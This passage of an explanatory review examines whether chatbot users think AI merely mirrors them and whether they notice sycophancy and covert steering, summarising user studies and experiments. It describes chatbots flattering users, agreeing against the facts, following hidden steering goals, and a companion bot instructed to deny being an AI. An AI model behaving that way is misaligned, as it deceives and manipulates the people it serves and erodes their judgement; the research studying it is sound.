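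*Where Information Comes From*, by the research organisation CNTI, found similar views in interviews with people in the United States and India who use chatbots at least once a week. An interviewee in India described chatbots as "nothing but a library" that holds what humans have stored. One in the United States said that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so cannot be biased. The first view is close to the belief that chatbots mirror humanity, and the second is the "neutral core" misconception from Lin's list. But at least one person called chatbots a black box and worried that they might covertly promote products, so some ordinary users do suspect that a chatbot might serve a hidden objective of its developer.

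*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026), the newest of these studies, gives no sign that the mirror belief is widespread, though it was not designed to measure that. It reports on focus groups in which lay people discussed generative AI chatbots. Participants formed their theories about chatbots by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", by using the chatbots and by comparing them with familiar objects. The paper sorts these theories into ideas about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, ideas about what a chatbot is like, and expectations of it. A mirror belief would fit easily in the first category, but the paper's summary of its findings does not mention one.

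Researchers sometimes use the word "reflection" for other ideas. Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024), in *Reflection of Its Creators*, interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts, mostly for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. When participants in either group talked about ethics, they tended to treat AI as something people make and use, which is close to the idea that AI reflects its makers. The interviewers also asked for a single word and an image to describe AI, but their published list of questions does not include one about where an answer comes from. Of the 25 members of the public, 20 had at least a bachelor's degree.

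Similarly, *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* has a theme called generative AI as "a reflection of human intelligence". Students in this theme compared AI to a brain, a wise person or a human who solves problems. They meant that AI resembles people, not that it reflects the person using it.

### When the chatbot works on the user's own words

The clearest cases of people describing AI as a mirror of themselves come from a study of a writing tool. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, all but one of them graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person and replaced self-criticism with something more constructive, a technique therapists call cognitive reframing.

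Many participants felt that the new version was an extension of their own thinking. One said it was "like a mirror" of their thoughts and feelings, "but in a different way". Another said the suggestions seemed to be "really coming from me". These remarks come close to the mirror belief, although the first participant conceded, by saying "in a different way", that the new version had added something.

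The model had added a good deal. Yang and colleagues had instructed it to look for distortions in the writer's thinking, challenge them, find a more balanced view and connect it to the writer's values. Participants saw only the finished text, not these steps. The researchers had also told the model to keep the writer's style, much as OpenAI told GPT-4o to match its users' tone. Participants knew that an AI had rewritten their story, but some of them still experienced the text as their own thinking, even though the instructions had changed what it said.

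Other participants instead saw the AI as another version of themselves, sometimes an annoyingly healthy one, or as an outsider giving advice. Participants' sense of having written the text fell by an average of 1.93 points on a five-point scale after the rewrite, and almost four in five reported a drop. Several could tell that something other than themselves had shaped the text. They complained that the tone was robotic or too grand, and one corrected a passage because the model had misunderstood the original.

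A tool that rewrites a person's own story is also unusually easy to see as a mirror. By contrast, a student who asks an electronics shop's chatbot about laptops gets facts and recommendations that were not in the question. The participants' remarks may therefore apply more to therapeutic writing than to chatbots in general.

Conversations with companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend or partner, are also mostly about the user's own life. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of why people use these chatbots, some participants said they felt more sure of who they were. One said that talking to an AI companion sharpened their views by letting them put into words what they already felt about identity and ethics. This user treated the conversation mainly as a way of thinking aloud, much like the people who told Vecchione's team that using a chatbot was similar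 to journaling.

Another participant had become more confident and wondered whether this came from working on their own problems or from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give". Someone who held the mirror belief would not have described the AI's praise that way. This participant had noticed that the AI habitually gave praise and suspected that it would have praised them anyway.

### What a metaphor given on request can show

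Cheng and colleagues have a good reason for asking about metaphors. People often struggle to say what they think of a complicated technology, and some treat computers as social beings without realising it, so a metaphor may reveal what a direct question would miss. The researchers also point to experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" infecting a city preferred rehabilitation, while those who read about it as a "beast" were more inclined to punish.

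But the researchers supplied the metaphor in those experiments, so the results show only that a metaphor can influence what people think. A metaphor that someone comes up with for a survey may not have been guiding them already. A participant who has to finish the sentence "AI is like" may write down the first thing that comes to mind and never think of it again.

The survey also collected only one metaphor per person, and people can hold several theories at once. Someone might compare AI to a search engine, because that is what they mostly use it for, and still put a flattering reply down to the way they asked. So the share of people who offer a mirror could be well above or well below the share who hold the mirror belief. A simple formula shows how far apart the two could be:

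believers = mirror answers × share that mean the user ÷ share of believers who would answer "mirror"

The survey is compatible with anywhere from less than 1 percent to more than a third of people holding the mirror belief. Mirror answers made up 3.6 percent of the total. If a tenth of those answers meant a mirror of the user, and half of all believers would choose that image when asked, then about 0.7 percent of people hold the belief. If half of the answers meant the user, but only one believer in twenty would think of a mirror, then about 36 percent do. The published examples make a tenth more plausible than half, but the survey doesn't show how many believers would think of a mirror.

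Asking people to predict what a chatbot will do would better reveal the belief they act on. Suppose the electronics shop rewrites its chatbot's instructions overnight, and the student sends the same message the next morning. Someone who thinks the answer only reflects the message should expect the same recommendation, apart from chance variation, while someone who thinks the shop also influences the answer should expect that it might change. A survey could put this case to a few thousand chatbot users without mentioning mirrors. The results would at least separate the mirror belief from other ideas that share its name.

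### Whether many users hold the belief

So no one has shown that many users hold the mirror belief. Some people experience a chatbot's words as their own thoughts, particularly when it works on their writing or their feelings, but nobody knows how many. Even these people don't necessarily think that only their own input matters.

The interviews better support a different premise, that many users leave the developer out when they think about a chatbot. All of Wang and colleagues' participants left the developer out when they drew ChatGPT, and some of CNTI's interviewees described chatbots as if no company had shaped the answers. This premise would still support part of the argument about oversight, because people who never think of the developer are unlikely to suspect it. But they would not necessarily see themselves as the cause of an odd answer.

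## Whether users notice sycophancy

The belief that a chatbot only reflects its user could protect people from sycophancy, because a mere reflection's praise would be worthless. Someone who applies the belief consistently should ignore compliments from a chatbot. Whether the belief protects them in practice depends on what they think the chatbot is reflecting and whether they remember the belief when it compliments them.

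### How much praise is worth

Suppose the student from the electronics shop asks a chatbot about a plan to start a laptop repair business on campus. Suppose also that half of such plans are good, and that the chatbot praises 95 percent of the good ones and 85 percent of the bad ones. Out of 100 good plans and 100 bad ones, it would praise 180, of which 95, or about 53 percent, are good. The praise should therefore raise the student's confidence that the plan is good from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

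When good and bad plans are equally common, the calculation is:

chance that a praised plan is good = *g* ÷ (*g* + *b*)

Here *g* is the share of good plans that the chatbot praises, and *b* is the share of bad plans that it praises. Users have to guess *b*, and their estimates depend heavily on the guess.

| Share of bad plans the user thinks the chatbot praises | Estimate after praise | Estimate if the chatbot withholds praise |
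|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 83 percent | 6 percent |
| 85 percent (correct) | 53 percent | 25 percent |
| 95 percent (same as for good plans) | 50 percent | 50 percent |

A user who guesses 20 percent is treating the chatbot like a fairly strict teacher, and ends up 30 points too confident. A user who thinks the chatbot echoes everyone ignores its praise and stays at 50 percent, which is almost right. But that user will also ignore a lack of praise, which is a mistake. A chatbot this generous rarely withholds praise, but it does so three times as often for bad plans as for good ones, so when it does, the estimate should fall to 25 percent.

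Real chatbots can come close to echoing everyone. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a user is likely to get an affirming answer whether they ask if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. To measure how much a model's feedback depends on the user's attitude, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a remark from the user, and had another model judge which feedback was more positive. Excluding ties, the feedback given with the remark was more positive 94.7 percent of the time when the user said they really liked the work, and 2.2 percent of the time when they said they really disliked it.

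Those figures are close to what the mirror belief predicts. But Naveed and Fain also ran the test with a system prompt that told the model to put accuracy before agreement, and the 94.7 percent figure fell to 65.2 percent. As in the GPT-4o episode, someone other than the user changed how strongly the model reflected its users.

### What the reflection shows

The belief that chatbots are mirrors doesn't specify which part of the user's input they reflect. If the student thinks the chatbot reflects their hopes, they can learn from praise only that they sounded hopeful, and their estimate should stay at 50 percent. The student may instead think it reflects the quality of the plan, and so take praise as evidence that the plan is good. If they also think bad plans never get praise, their estimate goes to 100 percent.

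Both students could tell an interviewer that the chatbot just gives back what you put in. The comparison with a mirror favours the second reading, since people look in a mirror to find out how they actually look. A survey that counted people who believe chatbots are mirrors, without asking what they think the mirror shows, would group the people whom flattery affects least with some of those it affects most.

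A chatbot that exaggerates slightly can also mislead someone who mistakes its answers for their own opinions. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes such a chatbot as a mirror that returns the user's beliefs "slightly amplified, every single time". Suppose a user is at 80 on the earlier scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, and each answer is 10% further from neutral than the message before it. If the user accepts each answer as their own view and continues from there, five answers take them to about 98. The same article reports a mathematical proof by Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues that a sycophantic chatbot can drive even a perfectly rational person to delusion.

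### Users who noticed

The Reddit user who explained flattery as mirroring appears in a study by Noshin and colleagues. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a forum about ChatGPT. They searched for 73 keywords taken from papers on sycophancy, then read the results and sorted the relevant ones by theme.

Users noticed sycophancy in four main ways. The simplest was to spot stock compliments, such as an answer that opened by calling a routine technical question beautiful. Others relied on what they already knew, like the person who gave ChatGPT startup ideas they knew were bad and found that it supported every one. Some compared ChatGPT's answers with those of Claude, Gemini, a search engine or a book. Others noticed that it reversed its answer when they reworded a question.

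One user advised against asking ChatGPT whether a banana could have made you ill, because its answer would lean towards yes. They recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead, so that the question would not reveal which answer you wanted. This user seems to have benefited from a weak version of the mirror belief, which holds that the user's wording greatly affects the answer but is not the only thing that does.

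Noshin and colleagues found three kinds of explanation for the sycophancy:

- **Training.** Some users blamed post-training, in which human raters prefer answers that agree with them. Others blamed the training text, because people in general like to please. The second idea treats the chatbot as a mirror of humanity.
- **A business decision.** Many users thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people using it. One of them cited GPT-4o's leaked instruction to match the user's vibe, which OpenAI has said did not cause the flattery.
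- **The user's own input.** One user wrote that AI is good at mirroring tone, and that if your inputs contradict each other, any intelligent system will become a yes-man. Another thought that everyone who uses ChatGPT shapes its manner.

The user who blamed contradictory inputs was applying the mirror belief, which affected whom they held responsible. Anyone who accepted that user's explanation would try to fix their own messages before complaining to OpenAI. The claim that users shape ChatGPT together is different and partly true, since OpenAI has used people's ratings in post-training.

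People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so the forum cannot show how many users never do, or whether those users are more likely to believe that chatbots are mirrors. The researchers estimate that negative feelings about sycophancy made up about 9.5 percent of the discussion and positive feelings about 10 percent, but these figures are hard to interpret because they come from counting words, and the search terms included "conversation", "letter" and "press".

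One post describes noticing sycophancy late. Its writer was convinced that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it. Then other people began saying that ChatGPT's eagerness to please was intentional, and the writer lost all motivation and gave up the project. In terms of the table, this person went from treating ChatGPT as a strict teacher to treating its praise as worthless. But worthless praise is not evidence that a project is bad, and this one may have been no worse than before the praise.

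### Users who did not notice

An experiment can show how many people miss sycophancy, because the researchers know who received it. For *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student had to fix two short programs that train a model to sort data, one predicting which people have high incomes and the other dealing with wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program with a chatbot's help.

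Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, without knowing that the two differed. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model checked each message for misconceptions and passed any it found to the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot usually corrected them. The other had additional instructions encouraging it to validate whatever the student believed. For example, if a student suspected the wrong error, the sycophantic chatbot would agree and supply code to fix that error. When a message contained no misconception, the two behaved much the same.

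The researchers scored each repaired program by its F1 score, which is high when a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Students achieved an average of 49 percent of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5 percent with the sycophantic one, which was too little to distinguish from no improvement. Results varied widely among students, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

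In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 students said they noticed no difference between the chatbots. Five noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations. Only seven described anything like sycophancy. The students also gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. But they said the less sycophantic one offered more alternative ideas and that their program improved more with it, so some of them had sensed the effect of sycophancy without recognizing it as the cause.

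Many students who did notice a difference between the chatbots thought they had caused it themselves. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another believed the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. A third noticed that one chatbot warned about mistakes while the other "just validated my ideas", but added that "it could have been the way I prompted".

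These remarks are the closest thing yet to direct evidence for the worry about the mirror belief. A hidden instruction had made the two chatbots different, and students who saw its effects blamed their own input. On average they were wrong. Bo and colleagues classified every question and found that students sent misconceived ones to both chatbots at similar rates. The researchers had also encouraged students to start from their own hypotheses with both chatbots, so a lack of open-ended questions probably doesn't explain the difference either.

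However, the students may not have held the mirror belief in general. Beginners often blame themselves when a tool gives poor results, and nobody asked these students whether they thought only their input mattered. Their explanation was also partly right, because the sycophantic chatbot would have caused little trouble for a student with no misconceptions for it to agree with.

Knowing that chatbots can be sycophantic did not help students much in noticing it. When asked about chatbots outside the experiment, 12 students described ones that had agreed with them too readily, but only four of these students were among the seven who described sycophancy in the experiment. The other eight included the student who blamed their own uninformed questions, who had told the interviewers that a chatbot's agreement makes them more sceptical. Neither how often students used AI nor how well they knew the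 subject predicted who noticed.

People notice sycophancy far better when a questionnaire tells them what to look for. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots that the researchers had made either high or low in sycophancy. The sycophantic chatbots scored 2.32 standard deviations higher, so the two sets of ratings overlapped only a little. Participants were especially good at recognising uncritical agreement, which is how Bo's sycophantic chatbot misled students.

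The chatbots in the two studies may not have been equally sycophantic, but the different questions probably explain much of the contrast. Asking people about flattery and agreement prompts them to look for both. Bo's students were trying to fix a program, and one said that if you are stuck in your own head, you keep following the same path and don't notice. Someone using a chatbot at home is usually also focused on a task, with nothing prompting them to check for sycophancy.

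### Good ratings for agreeable chatbots

Naveed and Fain tested whether people rate a more sycophantic chatbot differently. They used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini three personas: an objective one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, and a strongly sycophantic one that agreed even at the expense of the facts. A baseline version had no such instructions. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. In another, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had written.

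The researchers had already tested how well each version stood up to pressure. The model answered a factual question, and then a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a different answer. By the end, the objective persona was still right 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent, the mildly sycophantic persona 44.7 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 percent. On a general-knowledge test without pressure, all four scored between 53 and 55 percent. The instructions had changed how easily the model gave in much more than how well it answered neutral questions.

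People who discussed policy with the strongly sycophantic persona did not rate it significantly differently from the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. The objective persona did worse, averaging 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. People also found it less satisfying than any other version and trusted it less than the baseline. A developer who looked only at these ratings would have dropped the objective persona, which was the most accurate, and had no reason to prefer the baseline to the strongly sycophantic persona, which gives up almost every correct answer under pressure.

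The researchers did not ask participants whether they had noticed the sycophancy. Some may have noticed and enjoyed it. Others may have had little to notice, because accuracy was measured on separate tasks, and a discussion about the working week gives a chatbot few chances to abandon a correct answer. The baseline was also sycophantic. In one set of two-choice test questions, it chose the user's stated view 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 89.5 percent for the strongly sycophantic persona.

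The objective persona's instructions told it to be respectful, but they changed its manner as well as its willingness to disagree. Naveed and Fain could not separate the effects of these two changes, so the persona's low ratings don't prove that people dislike accuracy. In the email study, the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between the versions, so even attentive participants may have had no reason to think that one version was worse than another.

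### Mistaking agreement for objectivity

A chatbot can seem fairer when it agrees with the user. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), reports three experiments in which a total of 3,285 people talked to chatbots about political topics. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Yet participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

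Someone who holds the mirror belief might also call a chatbot unbiased, meaning either that it has no opinion of its own, like a mirror, or that it has heard both sides and favours neither, like a good judge. Its agreement is worth having only in the second case. The results don't show which meaning the participants had in mind. According to the researchers, the participants' attitudes changed because the sycophantic chatbots presented only one side of the facts, which is the opposite of what a good judge does.

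After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, participants were also more inclined to think they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. This would be expected if they took the chatbot's approval as a true picture of their merit. But Rathje and colleagues don't appear to have asked where participants thought the approval came from, and people can enjoy a compliment without having a theory about it.

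Myra Cheng, who also led the survey of metaphors for AI, and colleagues found similar results in experiments on personal advice (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*). They first compared 11 language models with people, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these users was in the wrong, but the models affirmed what the user had done in 51 percent of cases.

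The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict from their life and discussed it with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

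Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models had merely echoed them. In another experiment, people read advice about an imagined conflict and rated how objective the adviser was. Sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on those who gave higher ratings. This doesn't prove that the appearance of objectivity caused the stronger effect, since people may have rated the adviser as objective because they found the advice convincing.

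That experiment also tested whether distrust protects people. Half of the participants believed a person had written the advice, and the other half knew an AI had. Those who knew trusted the advice less, but it affected their judgement just as much. In the survey of metaphors, people who compared AI to a mirror also trusted it slightly less than others did, but such general distrust may do little to protect them from a compliment that seems true. To recognise the flattery, a user has to ask whether the chatbot would have said the same to somebody who was in the wrong.

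Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval but had no neutral version, so they can't say how far each moved people from where they would have ended up alone. They did try neutral replies, but people often read them as agreement. This could make sycophancy harder to notice, because a chatbot that raises no objection may seem to have considered the matter and approved.

### Allowing for flattery without mentioning it

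People might take a chatbot's sycophancy into account even if they don't report it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, suggest this as one possible reason for a result that surprised most of their colleagues. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to divide money between savings and shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for a few minutes with one of two chatbots.

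The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together after talking to it than they did when deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, and 82 percent expected sycophancy to drive people further apart.

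In the other version, the system prompt told the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of supporting considerations rose to 77 percent, and the moderating effect disappeared, leaving people about as far apart as if they had not used a chatbot. The additional flattery made a difference, so participants had not discounted it completely. The most likely explanation for the moderating effect is that the ordinary chatbot also gave people useful information, including some reasons against what they were planning.

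These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues because the comparisons differ. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved. Deciding how to divide $3 is also less personal than deciding whether you owe a friend an apology. Conlon and Schwardmann add that in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, standard models had no effect on attitudes, and only models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes did.

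Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have sensed a difference in the more sycophantic chatbot, since they rated it as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They knew that chatbots in the study might differ in style, but not that the difference was sycophancy. Naveed and Fain found no such drop in ratings for additional sycophancy. One possible reason is that each of their participants used only one version, while Conlon and Schwardmann's used both, and excessive agreement is easier to notice with something to compare it to. But Bo's students also used two chatbots, and most of them did not notice excessive agreement.

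Sensing the sycophancy did not make people more cautious. They were more certain of their decisions after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot than to the ordinary one, although the sycophantic one appears to have helped them less on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no significant difference in how the chatbots affected participants who named flattery or sycophancy as a drawback of AI and those who did not. If people who can name the problem are no better protected, a vague sense that the chatbot is reflecting them may not protect people either.

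## Whether users notice steering

Someone who thinks a chatbot only reflects its user should at least expect it to agree with them, so the mirror belief roughly predicts sycophancy. But it rules out steering, because a reflection can't push people towards something they didn't bring to it. A believer who notices such a push has to either give up the belief or find something in their own messages that could have caused it.

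It isn't obvious whether someone who believes chatbots are mirrors would notice steering. If an electronics shop's chatbot keeps bringing up a brand that a student never mentioned, a student who holds this belief might be more surprised than one who expects shops to promote things. But a chatbot can also steer by choosing which follow-up question to ask, or which of two true facts to mention first, and a believer could easily overlook that.

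Researchers who study steering don't appear to have asked participants whether they believe chatbots are mirrors. But several teams have secretly instructed a chatbot to steer participants and checked who noticed, and one let participants explain at length what they thought had happened.

### A companion with undisclosed goals

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes Day, a chatbot companion that the researchers built and gave to 22 adults to talk to for about a month. Participants knew that Day was an AI, but not that it followed a conversational strategy or started each session with a list of goals specific to them.

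Day had two strategies. Its instructions for the "vertical" one were to stay on a subject, ask probing questions and persist when the person tried to deflect. For the "horizontal" one, they were to follow the person's cues, change the subject often and "get bored". Day used the vertical strategy with every participant until 22 July, the horizontal one for the next month and the vertical one again after 22 August. Eighteen of the 22 participants talked to both versions, so for them Day's behaviour changed partway through the study without explanation.

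The goals were more personal. Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the participant's whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile, advice on how to talk to them, a selection of memories and goals for the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then used all of this and the strategy to write Day's messages. One participant had mentioned that she disliked coffee but drank it every day. Day's goals for her included exploring the "emotional and philosophical significance" of the habit.

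Everything in the profiles came from what participants had said, so their own words shaped Day's messages a good deal. But the instruction to dig deeper or change the subject did not come from them. Like the chatbot in the two-user example, Day both reflected its users and steered them, though towards topics rather than opinions.

The study required eight five-minute sessions, but participants chatted for an average of 3.4 hours and exchanged about 168 messages. Each then had a three-stage, 40-minute interview. For the first 20 minutes, the participant went through their transcripts with a researcher and highlighted anything that struck them. The researcher revealed nothing about how Day worked, so this stage recorded how participants had interpreted it on their own.

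They then spent ten minutes reading anonymous excerpts from other people's conversations. In one, Day discussed how power works in society, and in another it asked about the weirdest food someone had tried. Participants often began to suspect that replies they had taken as personal followed a pattern. Ordinary users rarely get to make this comparison, which helps separate what a chatbot reflects from what it adds.

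Finally, the researchers showed each participant the profile, advice, memories and goals that Day had been using, and explained the strategies.

### Sensing an agenda

Half of the participants (11) said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because of how it asked questions. One woman said Day kept asking until she felt pushed and needed time to relax. A man complained that the horizontal version changed the subject every five answers. Another participant said she mostly followed along and that Day had more control than she did.

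So people can notice steering, at least when it takes the form of persistent questions, but they can sense an agenda without knowing what it is. All 22 participants saw their conversations differently after the researchers revealed Day's goals, including the 11 who had sensed something. The woman who had felt pushed now thought Day might have been "the mastermind of our conversation". One man said he had had no clue that Day had conversational goals.

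Participants also found it hard to tell when the strategy had changed. Yun and colleagues report that people explained such shifts with their own theories, such as Day having an off day, when the researchers had in fact scheduled the changes. Users of commercial chatbots are in a similar position when a developer updates a model or tests two versions on different people.

### Mistaking a fixed strategy for learning

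Sixteen of the 22 participants thought Day had adjusted to their feedback. One believed that "it learned I didn't want to go deeper", but this participant was using the horizontal version, which never went deep with anybody.

In the evidence on how people explain a chatbot's behaviour, this is the clearest case of someone mistaking a fixed programme for responsiveness. The participant saw their own wishes in behaviour that the researchers had chosen weeks earlier. The mirror belief would produce a similar mistake, except that saying a chatbot has learned credits it with doing something, which the mirror belief does not. Both explanations trace the behaviour back to the user, so neither gives the user a reason to think about the developer.

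The mistake was also reasonable, given what the participant could see. The table compares Day with an imaginary chatbot that really adapts to how deep people want to go.

| What the user wants | Adaptive chatbot | Horizontal Day | Vertical Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A light conversation | Stays light | Stays light | Digs deeper |
| A deep conversation | Goes deep | Stays light | Digs deeper |

A user who wants a light conversation gets the same thing from horizontal Day as from the adaptive chatbot, so they can't tell from the conversation which one they have. Only a user who wants depth would find out. Similarly, users can't detect any push in a direction they already want to go.

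The table also suggests that people whose wishes vary should notice a fixed strategy most easily. Each strategy suited one participant only on some days. He was not always in the mood to analyse himself, and said that vertical Day didn't know when to stop, while horizontal Day sometimes didn't go deep enough.

After the reveal, 11 participants looked back more critically at moments when Day had seemed to pick up on a hint. Three laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour to try to influence it. Yet 16 still credited Day with adapting to them, and they were partly right. Day matched people's tone and language, and the researchers' system updated its profile of each person at the start of every session. But participants couldn't tell which parts of Day's behaviour depended on them.

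### Two participants who felt in control

One participant knew enough about language models to watch how Day used what he had told it. With each answer, he noticed which part of the earlier conversation it had drawn on, and he said this was why he never felt out of control.

His account was accurate but incomplete. The model did draw on his messages, but the strategy was in a part of its input that he couldn't see. Someone can know that a chatbot works from the text it receives without knowing everything that text contains. This technical knowledge could even make the mirror belief more convincing, because people who look for traces of their own messages in an answer will nearly always find some.

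Day surprised him once, when he tried to drop a subject and it objected that it was "invested now". He remembered this as one of the first moments when Day seemed different. After the reveal he approved of the strategies, because without them he might have been talking to a "wet blanket". But he also said he would rather not know the mechanics, since he would keep looking for hooks. He seems to have thought that watching for the steering would spoil the conversation.

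Another participant thought the reveal didn't matter. She compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without understanding how it works. She wasn't naive. She had been one of the hardest people to lead, even without a theory of where Day's questions came from. She often answered them with questions of her own, so that Day would work for her and not the other way round.

The comparison with a vacuum cleaner works only when the user and the maker want the same thing. A shop may gain a good deal if its chatbot recommends one laptop over another, but a vacuum cleaner's manufacturer has no stake in which room someone cleans. Day's strategies were also fairly harmless, and she might have cared more about the mechanism if it had been used to try to sell her something.

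### What the study of Day leaves uncertain

The 22 participants had an average age of 24. Many were students, and several worked with computers. The researchers found them by snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. They came from more than a dozen countries, but a sample this small and unrepresentative can't show how often users in general sense an agenda.

Participants also gave their accounts afterwards, looking back over weeks of conversation with the transcripts in front of them and a researcher beside them. Some may have seen things in the transcripts that they had missed at the time, and others may have felt an agenda and not thought to mention it. Taking part in a study may also have made people more watchful. Half of the participants (11) had tested what Day could do, for example by inventing a Confederate president who was Spider-Man.

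The instructions also told Day to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, it denied being an AI. This pretence could have affected the results in either direction. Five participants objected when Day described doing physical things such as making coffee, which may have made them more suspicious of it generally. But a chatbot that behaves like a friend also encourages people to explain its behaviour by moods and interests, as they would a friend's, rather than ask who wrote its instructions.

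### Spotting a manipulative answer on request

Day's users had to notice the steering on their own. *The Siren Song of LLMs* describes an easier test, in which 34 adults aged 18 to 29 compared manipulative answers with neutral ones. All had used a language model at least five times in the previous month. The researchers studied *LLM dark patterns*, manipulative or deceptive conversational tactics, designed or accidental, that lead users where they might not otherwise go.

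The researchers wrote 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, each illustrating a different tactic. Every scenario included two answers to the same message, similar in length and tone, but only one used the tactic. Participants did not know that one answer in each pair was manipulative. An interviewer asked them whether anything in either answer felt manipulative or deceptive, and the researchers counted a tactic as recognised if the participant picked out the manipulative answer and could say what was wrong with it.

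| Tactic | What the chatbot did | Participants who recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| Brand promotion | Added products with prices to advice about light and sleep | 31 of 34 |
| False authority | Posed as a licensed mental health counsellor | 29 of 34 |
| Padding | Gave a long explanation of a simple programming error | 19 of 34 |
| Flattery | Guessed that the user had an exceptionally high IQ | 17 of 34 |
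| Undisclosed sources | Summarised an article that was behind a paywall | 15 of 34 |

Participants noticed brand promotion, a kind of steering, much more often than flattery. This supports the idea that steering is easy to notice when it introduces something the user plainly didn't ask for. But the scenario was an obvious one, in which a user asked what colour of light would help them fall asleep and the chatbot recommended a $129.99 lamp. Fewer people would probably have noticed a chatbot that simply mentioned one brand a little more often than the others. Since each tactic appeared in only one scenario, the differences may be due as much to the scenarios as to the tactics.

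Another scenario involved a politically slanted answer about an election. One participant said it seemed designed to make them feel bad about one party, but that if they had been on the other side, they would "be happy and believe it and tell people". The participant who wanted light conversation had the same difficulty with Day.

The paper's totals are inconsistent. It reports that participants recognised the tactic in 310 of 374 comparisons, or about 9.1 of the 11 scenarios per person, but elsewhere it gives the average as "roughly 7.5". The number of participants who recognised flattery is 17 in one section and 25 in another. The interviewer explained the tactic to anyone who had found neither answer manipulative, so the higher figures may include people who changed their minds after the explanation, but the paper doesn't say so. The ranking of tactics by how often they were recognised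 is more reliable than the rates, because brand promotion is near the top and flattery near the bottom on either count.

The researchers give three main reasons why people missed a tactic:

- **It seemed normal.** Participants expected a chatbot to be friendly and thorough, so they took flattery for politeness and padding for helpfulness.
- **Their attention was on the task.** If the answer contained the information the user needed, some participants didn't care how the chatbot had delivered it, or didn't notice.
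- **They trusted the system more than themselves.** One woman said she would immediately assume the chatbot was right about her IQ. Another described a potentially biased suggestion as "objective fact".

Both these women rated their understanding of AI as low, but across the whole group such ratings were not clearly linked to whether participants noticed the steering. Experience with a particular tactic seems to have helped more. One participant was suspicious of the lamp because a chatbot had once answered a request for product advice with random Amazon links.

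None of the three reasons is the mirror belief. People can use that belief to explain an odd answer, but most of these participants had not found the answer odd. If people usually miss steering this way, correcting the belief would do little to help them notice it. Self-doubt is the closest of the three to the mirror belief, since a person who distrusts their own judgement may also blame their own wording, as some of Bo's students did when a sycophantic chatbot let them down.

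Steering is probably harder to notice in real use. A person chatting at home has no neutral answer to compare with and no interviewer asking whether anything feels manipulative. One participant admitted they wouldn't have recognised the flattery as manipulation if nobody had pointed it out. But participants were judging answers to somebody else's questions, and people with their own money or health at stake might read more carefully.

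### A slant that matches the user's own view

Writing assistants make steering especially hard to notice, because their suggestions continue the user's own sentences. In the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue either that it is good or that it is bad.

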